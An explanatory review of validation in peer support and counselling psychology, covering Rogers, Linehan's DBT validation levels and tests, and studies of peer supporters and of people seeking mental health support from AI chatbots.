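# Over-validation and under-validation in peer support, counselling psychology and AI replies to distressed people

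## Validation, peer support and counselling psychology

In counselling and clinical psychology, validation means showing people that what they feel, think or do makes sense, and in what respect. A supportive reply can go wrong by leaving out validation that a distressed person needed, or by affirming too much or the wrong thing, so that the person ends up worse off. Peer supporters, counselling psychologists and AI systems all give such replies, but their training and the rules that apply to them are very different.

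### What validation is and what it resembles

*Communication in youth mental health clinical encounters* defines validation as understanding and accepting another person's inner experience, and treats it as "distinct from agreement or approval". A helper can accept that a man is furious with his brother without accepting that the brother cheated him. Psychologists call the man's belief that he was cheated an appraisal, meaning a person's interpretation of what happened, why, and who is to blame. Agreeing with the appraisal is endorsement, which is separate from acknowledging the anger.

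Some fields define validation more narrowly. In chronic pain care, according to *Defining pain-validation*, a listener validates by acknowledging a report of pain, believing it and treating it as acceptable. The reported suffering matters more than the absolute severity of the pain. This rule suits pain, which nobody else can observe, much better than it suits a belief about another person's motives, which facts can contradict.

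Several other kinds of supportive reply look like validation. Suppose a manager has criticised a woman's report in front of her colleagues. She cannot sleep, she thinks the manager did it on purpose, and she expects to lose her job.

| Kind of reply | Example | What the speaker commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | "Most people would feel humiliated if that happened in front of the whole team." | The feeling makes sense, given what happened |
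| Empathy | "You keep going over it at night, and the shame comes back each time." | A reading of her inner state, which may be mistaken |
| Sympathy | "I'm so sorry. What a horrible day." | The speaker's own sorrow for her |
| Praise | "You write excellent reports." | A favourable judgment of her work |
| Reassurance | "They won't sack you over this." | A prediction the speaker may have no means of backing |
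| Agreement | "Your manager set out to humiliate you." | Her appraisal, including the motives of someone who is absent |

In practice, validation is not sharply separated from related kinds of support. *A Patient-Centered Ethical Framework for Irritable Bowel Syndrome Care* distinguishes empathy from sympathy by describing empathy as recognising distress without becoming emotionally involved, and treats validation as closely related to empathy. *Unlikely Storyteller*, a study of medical advice written by AI language models, codes supportive statements such as reassurance separately from validation, because a reply can contain one without the other. Ordinary messages often combine several kinds of support. *How Cancer Survivors Provide Support on Cancer-Related Internet Mailing Lists* includes the example "Like you, I am always scared before getting test reports". The writer validates the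 fear by admitting to the same one, which only someone in a similar position can honestly do.

### Rogers's conditions

Much counselling practice goes back to the American psychologist Carl Rogers, whose work helped shape the field in the 1940s, according to the encyclopedia entry *Counseling Psychology*. In a 1957 paper, Rogers proposed six conditions as necessary and sufficient for a client to change in therapy. The client and therapist must be in psychological contact, and the client must be vulnerable or anxious. The therapist must be genuine in the relationship, hold unconditional positive regard for the client, and understand the client's experience empathically. The client must also perceive that regard and understanding, at least minimally.

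Unconditional positive regard means accepting the client as a person, as fully when they voice spite or shame as when they voice something admirable. It does not oblige the therapist to share the client's conclusions. Genuineness, which Rogers also called congruence, means that what the therapist shows matches what the therapist experiences. A therapist who applauds a plan he privately thinks reckless may look accepting, but he is no longer being genuine. Rogers's conditions therefore discourage excessive affirmation. They also guard against too little affirmation, because the sixth condition requires the client to perceive the therapist's regard.

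Later therapies turned validation into a more deliberate technique. Dialectical behaviour therapy, developed by the psychologist Marsha Linehan, has explicit criteria for what a therapist should validate. Hadjiosif (2013), in *From strategy to process*, finds this consistent with the humanistic basis of counselling psychology, which asks practitioners to appreciate clients' experience without treating it as pathology. However, Hadjiosif cautions that therapists who think of validation as a strategy may lose touch with it when they focus on the therapeutic process.

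### Peer support

A peer supporter is a helper without a clinical license who draws on shared experience, some training, or both. The peer support movement has political roots. Penney (2018), in *Defining peer support*, notes that it appealed to people who had bad experiences in the psychiatric system and used peer support to cope with the effects. The features of peer support that Penney lists include voluntary participation, equitable relationships and the belief that giving help also heals the giver.

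The current official description of the peer worker's role in the United States is *Core competencies peer workers behavioral health services*, which the federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) last updated in February 2026. It adopts an older definition of the role as "offering and receiving help, based on shared understanding, respect and mutual empowerment", and lists 62 competencies in twelve groups. They include "Validates peers' experiences and feelings", as well as reassuring peers in distress and recognising threats to their safety. SAMHSA describes sharing one's own recovery story as unique to peer support, because most other roles in the field play it down or forbid it. The list does not include diagnosis, and the US government's *Peer Support Specialists* describes the work as nonclinical.

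Listening services such as Samaritans, the British crisis charity, and 7 Cups, an online chat platform, are a borderline case of peer support. They connect people in distress with volunteers, who may be trained in listening without having been through anything similar. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, Sim, Lee and Choo (2025) class both services as online peer support and observe that training and expectations vary a great deal across the field. They also find that the line between peer support and professional work is blurring, as peer programmes borrow from professional frameworks such as motivational interviewing, a method for helping people find their own reasons to change.

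### Counselling psychology

Counselling psychologists are trained to assess and treat psychological distress through a therapeutic relationship, and have legal responsibilities for that work. Under the American definition, from the Counseling Psychology Specialty Council, they deal with ordinary developmental problems as well as disorders, and "provide assessment, diagnosis, and treatment of psychopathology". The Canadian Psychological Association's *Counselling Psychology Definition*, approved in 2009, puts more emphasis on the relationship. It describes clients as agents of their own change, and their existing strengths and the therapeutic relationship as central mechanisms of that change.

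The duties are easiest to see in the rules of the Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC), the regulator for the United Kingdom. Under HCPC's *The standards of proficiency for practitioner psychologists*, in force since September 2023, a psychologist must:

- carry out and record a thorough assessment
- work out a formulation with the client, which is an account of what the difficulties are and how they may have arisen, and revise it when necessary
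- write a management plan with timescales, and evaluate it with recognised outcome measures
- take part in supervision, in which another practitioner reviews the work
- accept personal responsibility for decisions and be able to justify them

If someone questions a psychologist's practice, the HCPC compares it with these standards when deciding whether to act. UK law also protects the title "counselling psychologist", as Metanoia Institute's *Perspectives on counselling psychology* points out, so only people with the required training may use it.

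The clearer differences between counselling psychologists and peer workers are that psychologists carry out formal assessments, make treatment plans and answer to a regulator. Both roles involve supervision, since SAMHSA expects peer workers to use it too. Personal experience doesn't cleanly separate them either, because one HCPC standard that applies only to counselling psychologists requires them to understand therapy through their own life experience. Another standard, relevant to validation, requires psychologists to be able to work while holding competing explanations in mind, which a practitioner who has already endorsed the client's account of events will find hard.

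### Too much and too little

Over-validation means affirming more than the facts or the person's own goals support, or affirming so often that it does harm. A helper over-validates the woman with the critical manager if she wants to keep her job and the helper tells her that walking out tonight is the right response. Under-validation means failing to acknowledge what is understandable in a person's response, through dismissal, haste or an empty formula. A helper who goes straight to tips on writing better reports has under-validated her, and so has one who types "your feelings are valid" and moves on. Invalidation is more active. It means communicating that a feeling, thought or action is wrong, trivial or unacceptable when it makes sense.

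Over-validation and under-validation are descriptive labels, and neither appears to be an established clinical construct with its own scale. Invalidation is better established and has questionnaires such as the Perceived Invalidation of Emotion Scale, which Melissa Zielinski and Jennifer Veilleux published in 2018. Researchers have also measured narrower patterns related to over-validation, such as co-rumination (two people dwelling repeatedly on problems and bad feelings together), reassurance seeking (asking repeatedly to be told that a feared thing is not so) and accommodation (helping an anxious person avoid or neutralise a fear). Each has its own measures and literature, and a high score on one does not indicate over-validation in general.

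A reply can also over-validate and under-validate at the same time, so the two faults are not opposite ends of one scale. "He's a monster, just quit" endorses the woman's harshest appraisal but does not acknowledge her shame or her fear of losing her income. Adding or removing warmth would not fix the reply.

### The belief that peers validate and psychologists challenge

Many people believe that peers validate while psychologists challenge. The first half of this belief appears in guidance on peer support. *Value of peers* (2017) and *Peers Supporting Recovery from Mental Health Conditions* (2019) both state that peer support offers acceptance, understanding and validation "not found in many other professional relationships". They use nearly the same sentence and cite the same 2006 work for it, so they amount to one source, and the sentence gives no measurement. On the second half, Sim and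 colleagues describe clinicians as trained to assess risk and steer a conversation towards therapeutic goals, whereas peer supporters are often told to "hold space" and avoid prescriptive advice.

The official documents don't fit the belief well. The twelve core values in the *National Practice Guidelines for Recovery Peer Supports* (2013), which peer supporters across the United States ratified, include facilitating change and being honest and direct. The HCPC standards contain no duty to challenge a client.

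Professionals also validate people's distress, and their standing may give their validation a different effect. *People's experiences of distress and psychosocial care following a terrorist attack* draws on 18 interviews with survivors of the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. In ten of them, survivors described what the study calls authoritative validation, in which someone with specialist knowledge affirms a person's distress and entitlement to care. One survivor did not know whether their reaction was normal or a sign of "going crazy" until they spoke to a professional by telephone. A fellow survivor could have said "I felt that too", but would have had less authority to say how people generally react. The interviews record recollections of helpful and unhelpful care and do not show whether symptoms improved. *Practical psychosocial care for providers of pre-hospital care*, which concerns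 emergency workers, says that colleagues and family are often the most important sources of validation.

Statements of values describe what people in each role aspire to. Testing whether peers actually validate more than psychologists requires both groups to respond to, or judge, the same distress.

### How many people take distress to AI

A growing number of people take their distress to chatbots, though estimates of how many differ enormously. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two estimates, which may both be right because they count different things. One AI developer concluded that 0.01% of messages in a given week show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. Common Sense Media, an organisation that studies children's use of technology, reported that 72% of teenagers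 have used chatbots as companions.

Surveys of young people show the same problem. Powell (2026), in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, reports a US survey of 1,727 people in which almost one in five of those aged 12 to 21 used AI for mental health advice, up from one in eight a year earlier. Most had told neither a parent nor a physician. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, found a share of only 2.7% among 24,132 students in England. Their data date from February to May 2025, before some of the growth. They asked where students had found mental health support and listed AI as an option, while many other surveys ask people what they use AI for. They think this framing may have produced a more conservative figure. Of the English students who had used AI this way and rated it,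 56% called it helpful. About 92% of users also had other support, and 63% wanted more.

For adults, *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* cites a review that put the share at roughly 27% of AI users, with the warning that inconsistent definitions and unverified online respondents rule out an exact figure. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* gives national estimates of 24% of adults in the United States and 37% in the United Kingdom, but notes that robust epidemiological data do not yet exist. Use seems to be higher among people who are struggling. Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing for the science news site Hayadan, described an Israeli survey of 584 AI users in which 29.3% had used the tools at least once for emotional support or help with coping, compared with 47% of those who reported severe distress.

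Most of these figures show only how common such use is. The English ratings of helpfulness record students' opinions of the support, not whether their distress eased afterwards. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* reports survey responses from 157 people who named general-purpose AI as one of their sources of mental health support. Of these, 121 used it for advice or problem-solving and 86 for venting or feeling heard. Respondents could pick several uses, so at least 50 used it for both.

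## How dialectical behaviour therapy decides what deserves validation

To avoid affirming too much or too little, a helper has to know which parts of a person's reaction deserve affirming. Marsha Linehan gave the most explicit answer in "Validation and Psychotherapy", a chapter in the American Psychological Association's *Empathy reconsidered* (1997). Linehan argues on clinical grounds for what therapists should affirm and how, but the chapter does not report a trial of whether clients who receive such affirmation recover.

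Linehan developed dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) for suicidal people with borderline personality disorder, a diagnosis marked by intense emotions and unstable relationships. According to the theory behind DBT, invalidation helps cause the disorder. In its clinical guidance, NHS Scotland describes invalidation as a continuum from having an opinion dismissed as "stupid" to severe neglect and abuse, and says it may do particular damage to people with an emotionally sensitive temperament. Many of them go on to dismiss their own reactions in the same way. A DBT therapist tries to reverse this by teaching clients to recognise which of their reactions make sense, which the therapist could not do by affirming everything.

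### Validation does not make a response valid

Linehan argues that a therapist who validates is acknowledging validity that already exists, and that the therapist's approval cannot create it. This differs from an everyday use of the word, in which a car park attendant validates a ticket by stamping it and the stamp makes the ticket valid.

A man might write to a helper about a close friend, "She hasn't answered for two days. She obviously hates me. I'm going to block her." If the helper replies that she clearly does hate him, he may feel supported, but neither of them has learned anything about the friend. A dismissive reply doesn't change the facts either. If two days of silence would hurt most people in his position, his hurt makes sense whether or not anyone tells him so.

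The message contains one fact (the silence), an appraisal (she hates me) and a planned action (blocking her). It doesn't name a feeling, although hurt and worry are reasonable guesses. NHS Scotland recommends helping patients make similar distinctions between an experience, the reasons they give for it, the conclusions they draw and the actions they take. It advises accepting beliefs and emotions while questioning where they came from and what follows from them.

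### The two tests

Linehan's criteria amount to two tests. A response passes the grounding test if it fits its antecedents, meaning that the facts, or a sound inference from them, support it. It passes the effectiveness test if it helps the person towards their ultimate goals. The current *DBT Skills Training Manual* (Linehan, 2025) similarly defines effective behaviour as behaviour that brings the most good outcomes and the fewest bad ones.

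A response can pass one test and fail the other. An employee may be right that her manager dislikes her and still damage her prospects by saying so in a meeting. A student may revise better because he expects to pass an exam, even if he has no good reason to expect it.

Whether a response deserves validation can also depend on the period a therapist considers. NHS Scotland gives the example of Bill, whose friend did not phone as promised. Bill felt angry and let down, decided that the friend no longer liked him, and cut himself to reduce his anger. His conclusion was understandable given his history, because people who failed to phone him in the past had been ending the friendship, but his present evidence was one missed call. Cutting had also relieved his anger before, so it served his immediate goal, but it left him ashamed and scarred, and he had been trying to do it less.

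The guidance describes Bill's belief that only self-harm would reduce his anger as both valid and probably incorrect. It was valid because he had learned it from a past in which nothing else had worked, but something else could probably work now.

The same tests can be applied to the man's message, on the assumption that he would like to keep the friendship.

| Part of the message | Do the facts support it? | Does it serve his goals? |
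|---|---|---|
| Feeling: hurt and worry, which he has not named | Yes. Silence from a close friend is a good reason for both. Despair at being hated would go beyond what he knows. | It can. Worry may prompt him to find out what happened, unless it pushes him to act first. |
| Appraisal: "She obviously hates me" | Not yet. Illness, a broken phone, a busy week or real annoyance would all explain two days of silence. His history may explain why he thinks of hatred first. | No. Certainty gives him a reason to stop looking for other explanations. |
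| Action: blocking her | Only if the appraisal is right. | In the short term, because it ends the waiting. In the long term it could cost him the friendship, and it shuts out the reply that would settle the question. |

Different facts would change these answers. If the friend had spent a month insulting him and he wanted to be rid of her, blocking her could pass both tests. If she had written on Monday that she never wanted to hear from him again, a helper who kept suggesting her phone was broken would invalidate a well-grounded belief.

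DBT also teaches clients to apply the grounding test themselves, through a skill called "check the facts". *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* presents this skill as the counterpart of validation, for use when clients treat an emotion as evidence about the outside world, as in "If I am angry, he must have done something wrong". The man may be doing something similar if he takes his feeling of rejection as proof that his friend has rejected him.

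### Six levels of validation

Linehan also describes six ways of validating, which she calls levels. Each of the example replies below responds to the same message.

| Level | What the helper does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Paying attention | Listens, and shows it | "I'm with you. When did you last hear from her?" |
| 2. Reflecting accurately | Restates what the person said, without judging it | "It's been two days, you've concluded that she hates you, and you want to block her." |
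| 3. Voicing the unsaid | Offers a guess at a feeling or thought the person has not expressed | "I wonder if you're more hurt than angry. Is that right?" |
| 4. Explaining by causes | Connects the response to the person's history or biology | "You told me your last close friend went quiet before she dropped you. I can see why silence frightens you." |
| 5. Finding sense in the present | Shows why the response is reasonable given current facts or goals | "She matters to you and she's gone quiet. Most people would be uneasy by now." |
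| 6. Radical genuineness | Treats the person as a capable equal | "I'd find the waiting hard too. I also think you might regret blocking her before you know what happened." |

A helper can pay attention and reflect accurately without taking any view of the friend. Palo Alto University's *Validation in DBT*, a training page for clinicians, advises restating what clients say without parroting, distorting or adding to it. Even a small omission can distort what the client said. "You've concluded that she hates you" reports the man's belief, whereas "So she hates you, and you want to block her" endorses it.

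Linehan warns that the third level of validation, voicing what a person has not said, can do great harm. A correct guess may show people that their reaction makes enough sense for someone else to work it out, but a wrong guess made with a therapist's authority implies that they do not know their own minds. This is most dangerous for clients who already distrust their own reactions, because they may accept the therapist's version. According to Palo Alto University, it is safer to phrase the guess as a question and be willing to be wrong. "You're angry because you can't bear being alone" gives the man much less room to disagree than the example in the table.

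In Bill's case, explaining by causes applies to the history that made his conclusion understandable, and finding sense in the present applies to the evidence he had that day. A helper can tell the man that, after losing a friend this way, he would naturally expect to lose another, but she cannot honestly tell him that two days of silence show that his friend hates him. The reverse mistake is to attribute a reaction to someone's past when the present already justifies it. If the friend had told him never to contact her again, saying "this must be bringing up your childhood" would treat an ordinary reaction as a symptom. NHS Scotland lists interpreting normal experiences as pathological among the things patients often find particularly invalidating, along with minimising problems, inappropriate reassurance and turning to the positive too soon.

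Some descriptions of the fifth level blur this distinction. Palo Alto University calls it normalising, or telling clients that their behaviour is typical of what anyone would do. But a common reaction is not always well grounded. Many people would suspect the worst after two days without a reply, and most of them could be mistaken. On the same page, the university rules out normalising what is not normal, which helps, but it does not address reactions that are both normal and wrong.

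Radical genuineness, the sixth level, validates the person more than any particular response of theirs, and is close to what Carl Rogers called genuineness. In the short training video *Levels of Validation*, Linehan explains it as a way of showing equality, in which a helper may point out that other people have made the same mistake. She adds that treating people as though something is seriously wrong with them will always come across as invalidating. A higher level of validation does not mean more agreement, because a helper who hides an honest doubt in the belief that the person could not cope with it is treating them as fragile.

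### Validating the invalid

Linehan's definition rules out validating the invalid, which means affirming a response as sound when it is neither well grounded nor effective. It still allows validating something within a mistaken belief or a harmful act. Bell writes in *Validation* that clinicians can also validate misappraisals and problematic thinking, but that this is "trickier".

A dialogue in the NHS Scotland guidance shows how a therapist might do this. Bill's therapist first summarises what happened and checks that she has understood. She then says that anyone would feel angry and let down "if they thought their friend had snubbed them". The "if" lets her validate the anger as a consequence of what Bill believed without confirming the belief. She asks how he knew that the friend had let him down deliberately, and Bill himself suggests that the friend may have run out of credit or lost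 his phone.

She then says she can see why he made that judgement when so many people have let him down before, and why he cut himself, since it was the only thing he knew had worked. Finally, she reminds him of the shame and the scar, and asks whether the skills he has been learning might have been worth trying first. She validates him four times without saying that the friend rejected him or that cutting was a good choice. The dialogue is a teaching example, not evidence that real patients respond as Bill does.

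Validation can be accurate but badly timed. DBT draws on behavioural psychology, in which a reinforcer is anything that makes the behaviour before it more likely to recur, and Bell lists reinforcing skilful behaviour among the purposes of validation. Validation could also reinforce behaviour that the client wants to stop. Palo Alto University therefore tells clinicians not to validate immediately after a problem behaviour, and to watch whether the behaviour becomes more or less frequent. If the man received an hour of warm attention every time he blocked someone, and a brief reply whenever he waited, even accurate validation might teach him to block people.

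This advice is hard to follow when a client has just admitted something shameful, because holding back validation may feel like a punishment for honesty. Palo Alto University also says that clinicians should not invalidate clients who disclose harmful behaviour, and calls the line between validating and reinforcing a fine one. A therapist can acknowledge the distress and the honesty of the disclosure, then spend most of the conversation on what the client could do next time. A helper can use Linehan's two tests to identify what is true enough to affirm, but needs to observe the effect on the person to know how much to say and when.

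### Why DBT combines acceptance with change

Linehan began using validation this way after problems with standard cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change the thoughts and behaviours that keep their difficulties going. In Clearer Thinking's *Improving your skill of emotional regulation (with Shireen Rizvi)* (2026), the clinical psychologist Shireen Rizvi says a typical response from Linehan's suicidal clients to the emphasis on change was "If I could change all of these things, I would have already". They felt that the therapist had not grasped how large their problems were. In Linehan's analysis, a therapist who works only on change tells clients that their own reactions are the problem, as invalidating people in their lives had done.

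Acceptance alone can also be invalidating. People come to therapy because they are suffering, and a therapist who only accepts their situation may seem not to notice how badly they need it to improve. Rizvi describes the message of such a therapy as "your life is miserable, but that's the way it is". DBT therefore aims to balance acceptance and change. Linehan and colleagues later ran a trial in which one group received validation but no change strategies.

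A helper who offered the man with the silent friend only change would go straight to the evidence and ask how many of his friends have taken two days to reply before. That is a good question, but on its own it suggests that his thinking is the only problem. A helper who offered only acceptance might tell him every evening how painful the waiting must be, and he would still not know what to do about it.

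Sometimes the problem lies outside the client. Psychiatric Times' *Validation of Minoritized Experiences* argues that when clinicians work only on the thoughts and behaviour of people whose distress comes from systemic problems, they imply that "the problem lies within you". By contrast, it treats changing the interpretation as the right treatment for someone with panic disorder who mistakes a fast heartbeat for a heart attack. Linehan's grounding test would separate the two cases only if the clinician investigates the facts before deciding that the client's appraisal is distorted.

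In *Just What Is "Dialectical" About Dialectical Behavior Therapy?* (2017), the psychologist David Kronemyer objects to calling this balance dialectical. In philosophy, a dialectic moves from a thesis to an opposing antithesis and then to a synthesis that replaces both. Kronemyer points out that the opposite of validation is rejection, not change, and that clients can have both validation and change. He thinks the two ideas are complementary, and that asking clients to hold them at once as opposites confuses many of them.

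Kronemyer is right that validation and change are not opposites, so a helper can tell the man in the same reply that his hurt makes sense and that his conclusion may be wrong. The objection does less to weaken Linehan's clinical claim that clients may feel invalidated when either acceptance or change is missing, because that claim does not depend on the philosophical term.

### Three replies to the message

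An under-validating reply might be: "It's only been two days. People get busy. Try not to overthink it." This ignores his hurt, and "only" implies that his reaction is out of proportion before the helper knows anything about the friendship. Busyness is still a plausible explanation, and the advice might spare him a mistake.

An over-validating reply might be: "You're right, nobody who cared about you would ignore you for two days. Block her. You deserve better." This treats an untested appraisal as fact and approves a plan that could make him lose something he wants. It also under-validates him, because it never mentions that he might be hurt or worried.

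A well-judged reply might be, "Two days of silence from someone you're close to would hurt, and I can see why you want the waiting to stop. I don't think we know yet why she hasn't answered. If you block her now, you won't see any reply she sends. Has she gone quiet like this before? If it turned out she had an ordinary reason, would you want to keep the friendship?"

This last reply validates the hurt on the basis of present facts. It acknowledges that blocking would end the waiting before naming the drawback. It says the reason for the silence is unknown and does not claim that the friend likes him. To apply the tests, the helper asks for evidence about the friend's habits, then asks him what his goal is instead of assuming it. If he answers that the friend goes silent whenever she wants to punish him and that he has been trying to leave the friendship for a year, the helper should revise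 her view of the plan.

The reply also leaves out his past. He mentions no earlier losses in the message, so attributing his fear to them would be the kind of guess that Linehan warns about.

### Who decides what is valid

Linehan's tests don't fully settle what deserves validation, because someone has to apply them. In a therapy session that is usually the therapist, who may know less about the client's life than the client does but have more authority to say what is reasonable.

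Critics of the borderline diagnosis think that this authority often works against patients. In *The epistemic injustice of borderline personality disorder*, Watts (2024) uses the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, the wronging of people in their capacity as knowers. One form Watts describes is testimonial quieting, in which listeners dismiss a speaker's ability to give worthwhile testimony. A clinician who expects patients with this diagnosis to misread other people may decide that a patient's appraisal fails the grounding test without checking any facts. In *Using Art to Undermine Epistemic Injustice in DBT Research*, Bailey and Tracey make the related criticism that the literature on DBT skills training gives more weight to practitioners and researchers than to the people who receive the training.

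These criticisms are a reason to divide authority between helper and client, but they do not require the helper to accept every appraisal. Whether an appraisal is well grounded should depend on the facts, and the client often knows more of them. Clients also know their own goals best, although a therapist may know more about how a plan usually turns out. According to Palo Alto University, the person who receives a reply is the judge of whether it felt validating. A man who feels validated by being told "she obviously hates you" can report that feeling accurately, but his report is not evidence of what his friend thinks.

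Helpers should also apply the grounding test to their own beliefs. "She's probably just busy" has no more evidence behind it than "she hates me", even though it is kinder and perhaps more often true. A helper who has read three sentences about a friendship can call "she hates me" unproven, but has no basis for calling it false.

The effectiveness test is hard to apply because people's goals conflict. The man may want both to keep his friend and never to feel this anxious again, and blocking her serves the second goal fairly well. Linehan's emphasis on ultimate goals favours the longer view, but a therapist who decides which of his goals is ultimate could easily substitute her own values for his. Asking him, as the well-judged reply does, reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because someone in distress may answer differently a day later.

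### Whether the rule is empty if all behaviour is valid

DBT therapists assume that every response is valid in some respect. Hadjiosif discusses this idea as a "grain of wisdom" in every client communication and problematic behaviour. In the video, Linehan calls explaining a response by its causes "super easy" because "all things are caused".

If having a cause were enough to make a response valid, the rule would exclude nothing. The man's plan to block his friend has causes, but so would a plan to wait or to send her forty abusive messages, so the rule could not help him choose between them.

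Dialectical behaviour therapy assumes that something in a person's response is always valid, but this is informative only if the helper says in what respect the response is valid. A helper might tell a man, "It makes sense that you want to block her, because it would stop the waiting." This claim is specific enough to be wrong, since he might not mind the waiting and might want to frighten her. It also leaves the helper free to say that the plan is likely to fail him in the long run. If the helper says only "Your plan is valid", without saying how, the man could reasonably hear it as approval. The assumption therefore works better as an instruction to keep looking for what is valid than as a conclusion about what the helper has found.

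Popular accounts of DBT sometimes drop this qualification. *Validation in DBT*, published by the treatment provider Skyland Trail, sensibly advises responding to the loneliness and fear of someone who says that nobody likes them, rather than debating whether "nobody" is accurate. But it then describes emotional truth as "always valid, even if the facts aren't". That holds if it means only that emotions have causes and that people really feel them. It doesn't hold under the grounding test, because an emotion can rest on a mistake, as when someone is understandably terrified by a harmless noise.

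### How counselling psychologists have received the scheme

Hadjiosif relates Linehan's levels of validation to counselling practice in *Counselling Psychology Review*. He calls DBT's focus on validation illuminating, though he worries about treating validation as a strategy.

The worry is easiest to see when the problem is between the client and the therapist. Suppose a client says coldly that the therapist seemed bored last week. A therapist thinking strategically may look for the right level of validation and correctly explain why a person with the client's history would notice signs of boredom. The client may only have wanted to know whether the therapist was bored. Radical genuineness should lead the therapist to answer, and NHS Scotland likewise tells therapists to admit their errors as soon as possible. But a therapist who uses genuineness as a technique for the sixth level could stop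 being genuine, as Hadjiosif fears.

Another reservation from within the field is about the kind of evidence behind DBT. In *Client experiences of receiving adapted Dialectical Behaviour Therapy (DBT)*, a doctoral thesis in counselling psychology, Childs-Fegredo (2016) accepts that there is sufficiently robust evidence that the therapy reduces symptoms of borderline personality disorder. However, she describes that research as dominated by a neo-positivist approach, which favours what investigators can measure from outside, and her own study examines clients' accounts of the therapy and how it changed them. One article and one thesis do not represent the whole profession, and neither disputes Linehan's two tests. Symptom scores for a whole course of DBT also cannot show whether therapists validated the right things, because clients receive skills training and other help at the same time.

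## How peer supporters and professionals judge the same reply

Peer supporters and professionals may apply Linehan's tests differently. Sim and colleagues had six professionals review conversations by twelve peer supporters, and most of the professionals' complaints were about too little validation. They thought that supporters had hurried past the client's feelings, guessed at them or acknowledged them with a stock phrase. If peers over-validated and professionals corrected them, most of the complaints should have been about too much agreement.

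### What the professionals objected to

The twelve supporters came from programmes in Singapore and had trained in peer support, psychological first aid (basic emotional and practical help for people in crisis), or both. Each had one text conversation, lasting about 30 minutes on average, with a simulated client who raised worries about school, friendships and the future. The client ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. The chat window also offered AI-written suggestions, which nine supporters used. Afterwards the supporters watched recordings of their conversations and explained what they had been trying to do.

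The professionals were four counsellors, a clinical psychologist and a medical social worker. Each watched two recordings and commented aloud. None had the title of counselling psychologist, so the study compares peers with mental health professionals more generally.

| What the supporter did | The professional's objection | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Offered practical steps early on | The client had little chance to reflect first | Under-validation through haste |
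| Kept repeating phrases such as "Thanks for sharing" | They sounded formulaic | Under-validation through an empty formula |
| Wrote "I am just like you too" and described a personal way of coping | It did not fit the client's low energy | Under-validation, despite the shared experience |
| Asked the client to focus on leaves turning yellow | Distraction may suppress a feeling | Under-validation through avoidance |
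| Took the client's agreement as progress | The client may only have wanted to please | Misreading the client |
| Did not explore a remark about wanting to "escape from all these" | It could have been a sign of danger | Missed risk |

The labels in the last column are based on the earlier definitions of over-validation and under-validation, and were not used by the professionals. The professionals also noticed supporters naming emotions and motives that the client had not expressed, an error Linehan warns about at her third level of validation. They judged ten of the twelve conversations too demanding for the client because supporters wrote long or abstract messages or asked several things at once.

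The professionals did not object to validation itself, and one praised a supporter who answered "Yes, it is indeed normal" when the client doubted whether its feelings were legitimate. They also accepted encouragement, informal reassurance and limited self-disclosure as appropriate for the peer role, even where these departed from counselling norms. They were less consistent about particular phrases. One praised "I totally get how you're feeling", although the group advised against overgeneralised phrases such as "I understand".

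The clearest disagreement between a supporter and a reviewer was about one of the shortest sessions. The supporter said they had tried, largely subconsciously, to make the client feel "like they are in it together". The professional who watched the recording thought the conversation moved too quickly and resembled coaching. Peer supporters could also be wary of excessive warmth. One worried that telling a client "I'm here for you, you are not alone" too early could make the client dependent.

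The study is small, and only one professional reviewed each session, so another might have judged the same session differently. Some of the stock phrases may have come from the AI suggestions, which several supporters found generic or "textbook". The simulated client was also unusually compliant. One reviewer called it "too helpful", and the professionals doubted that a real person in distress would become cheerful within 11 minutes.

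Over-validation is hard to observe when the client is compliant. A real person might press a supporter to agree that a friend is cruel, or repeatedly ask for the same reassurance. The study is therefore stronger evidence that these supporters sometimes under-validated than that they would avoid over-validating under pressure. No distressed person received the replies, so the study measured only professionals' opinions of them.

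### What made support seekers feel understood

*Machine and Human Understanding of Empathy in Online Peer Support* (Syed, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2024) used conversations from Cheeseburger Therapy, a text platform where trained peers guide people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. The main analysis covered 100 practice sessions between trainees, in which one trainee sought help with a real personal problem and the other provided it.

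Syed and colleagues report that 85% of the support seekers said they felt "heard and understood", but it is unclear how many people that percentage is based on. They divide all 100 sessions into 85 with high empathy and 15 with low empathy, but also state that only 72 had feedback from the support seeker.

EPITOME, a computational model trained on Reddit posts, gave the helpers an average empathy score of 1.69 out of 6. A reply can earn up to two points each for emotional reactions, interpretations (showing an understanding of the person's experience) and explorations (asking about that experience).

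The two results conflict less than they seem to. A reply earns six points only if it expresses strong warmth, shows specific understanding and asks a specific question. The model scored an average of 33 exchanges per session, and few people would want that many six-point replies in a row. The model's developers never set six as the target, and untrained Reddit users averaged 1.09.

The model also made obvious mistakes, such as giving the one-word reply "helpful?" full marks for exploration. Its interpretation scores matched those of two human raters 59% and 52% of the time, while the raters matched each other 79% of the time. A low score from such a model therefore cannot be treated as a professional's judgment that the peers lacked empathy.

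The support seekers' comments are more informative. Emotional validation, or the lack of it, came up in 23 of 60. One person found a helper "great at verifying their understanding" but said the helper "missed the element of empathy and care". Another did not entirely connect with the thinking errors that the helper discussed, but felt understood once the helper described a similar experience. Accurate reflection, Linehan's second level, was not enough for the first person. The second benefited from the helper's self-disclosure, which Sim's professionals accepted only in small amounts.

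Too many questions could also make a conversation worse. Sessions in which people did not feel understood had a higher average exploration score (0.95) than those in which they did (0.66). Some support seekers said questions had left them confused or rushed, and eight comments described pressure to conform to the therapy technique. Professional methods may therefore cause under-validation when a helper follows them too rigidly. But trainees were rating fellow trainees just after a session, and how they felt then does not show whether they were better off a week later.

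### Which skills went with later wellbeing

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Digital Support Effective?*, followed symptoms for longer. They analysed chats between volunteers and anonymous support seekers on a large peer support platform, where volunteers must complete about an hour of training. Support seekers could take two-question screening tests for depression and anxiety, each scored from 0 to 6, and repeat them after at least two weeks.

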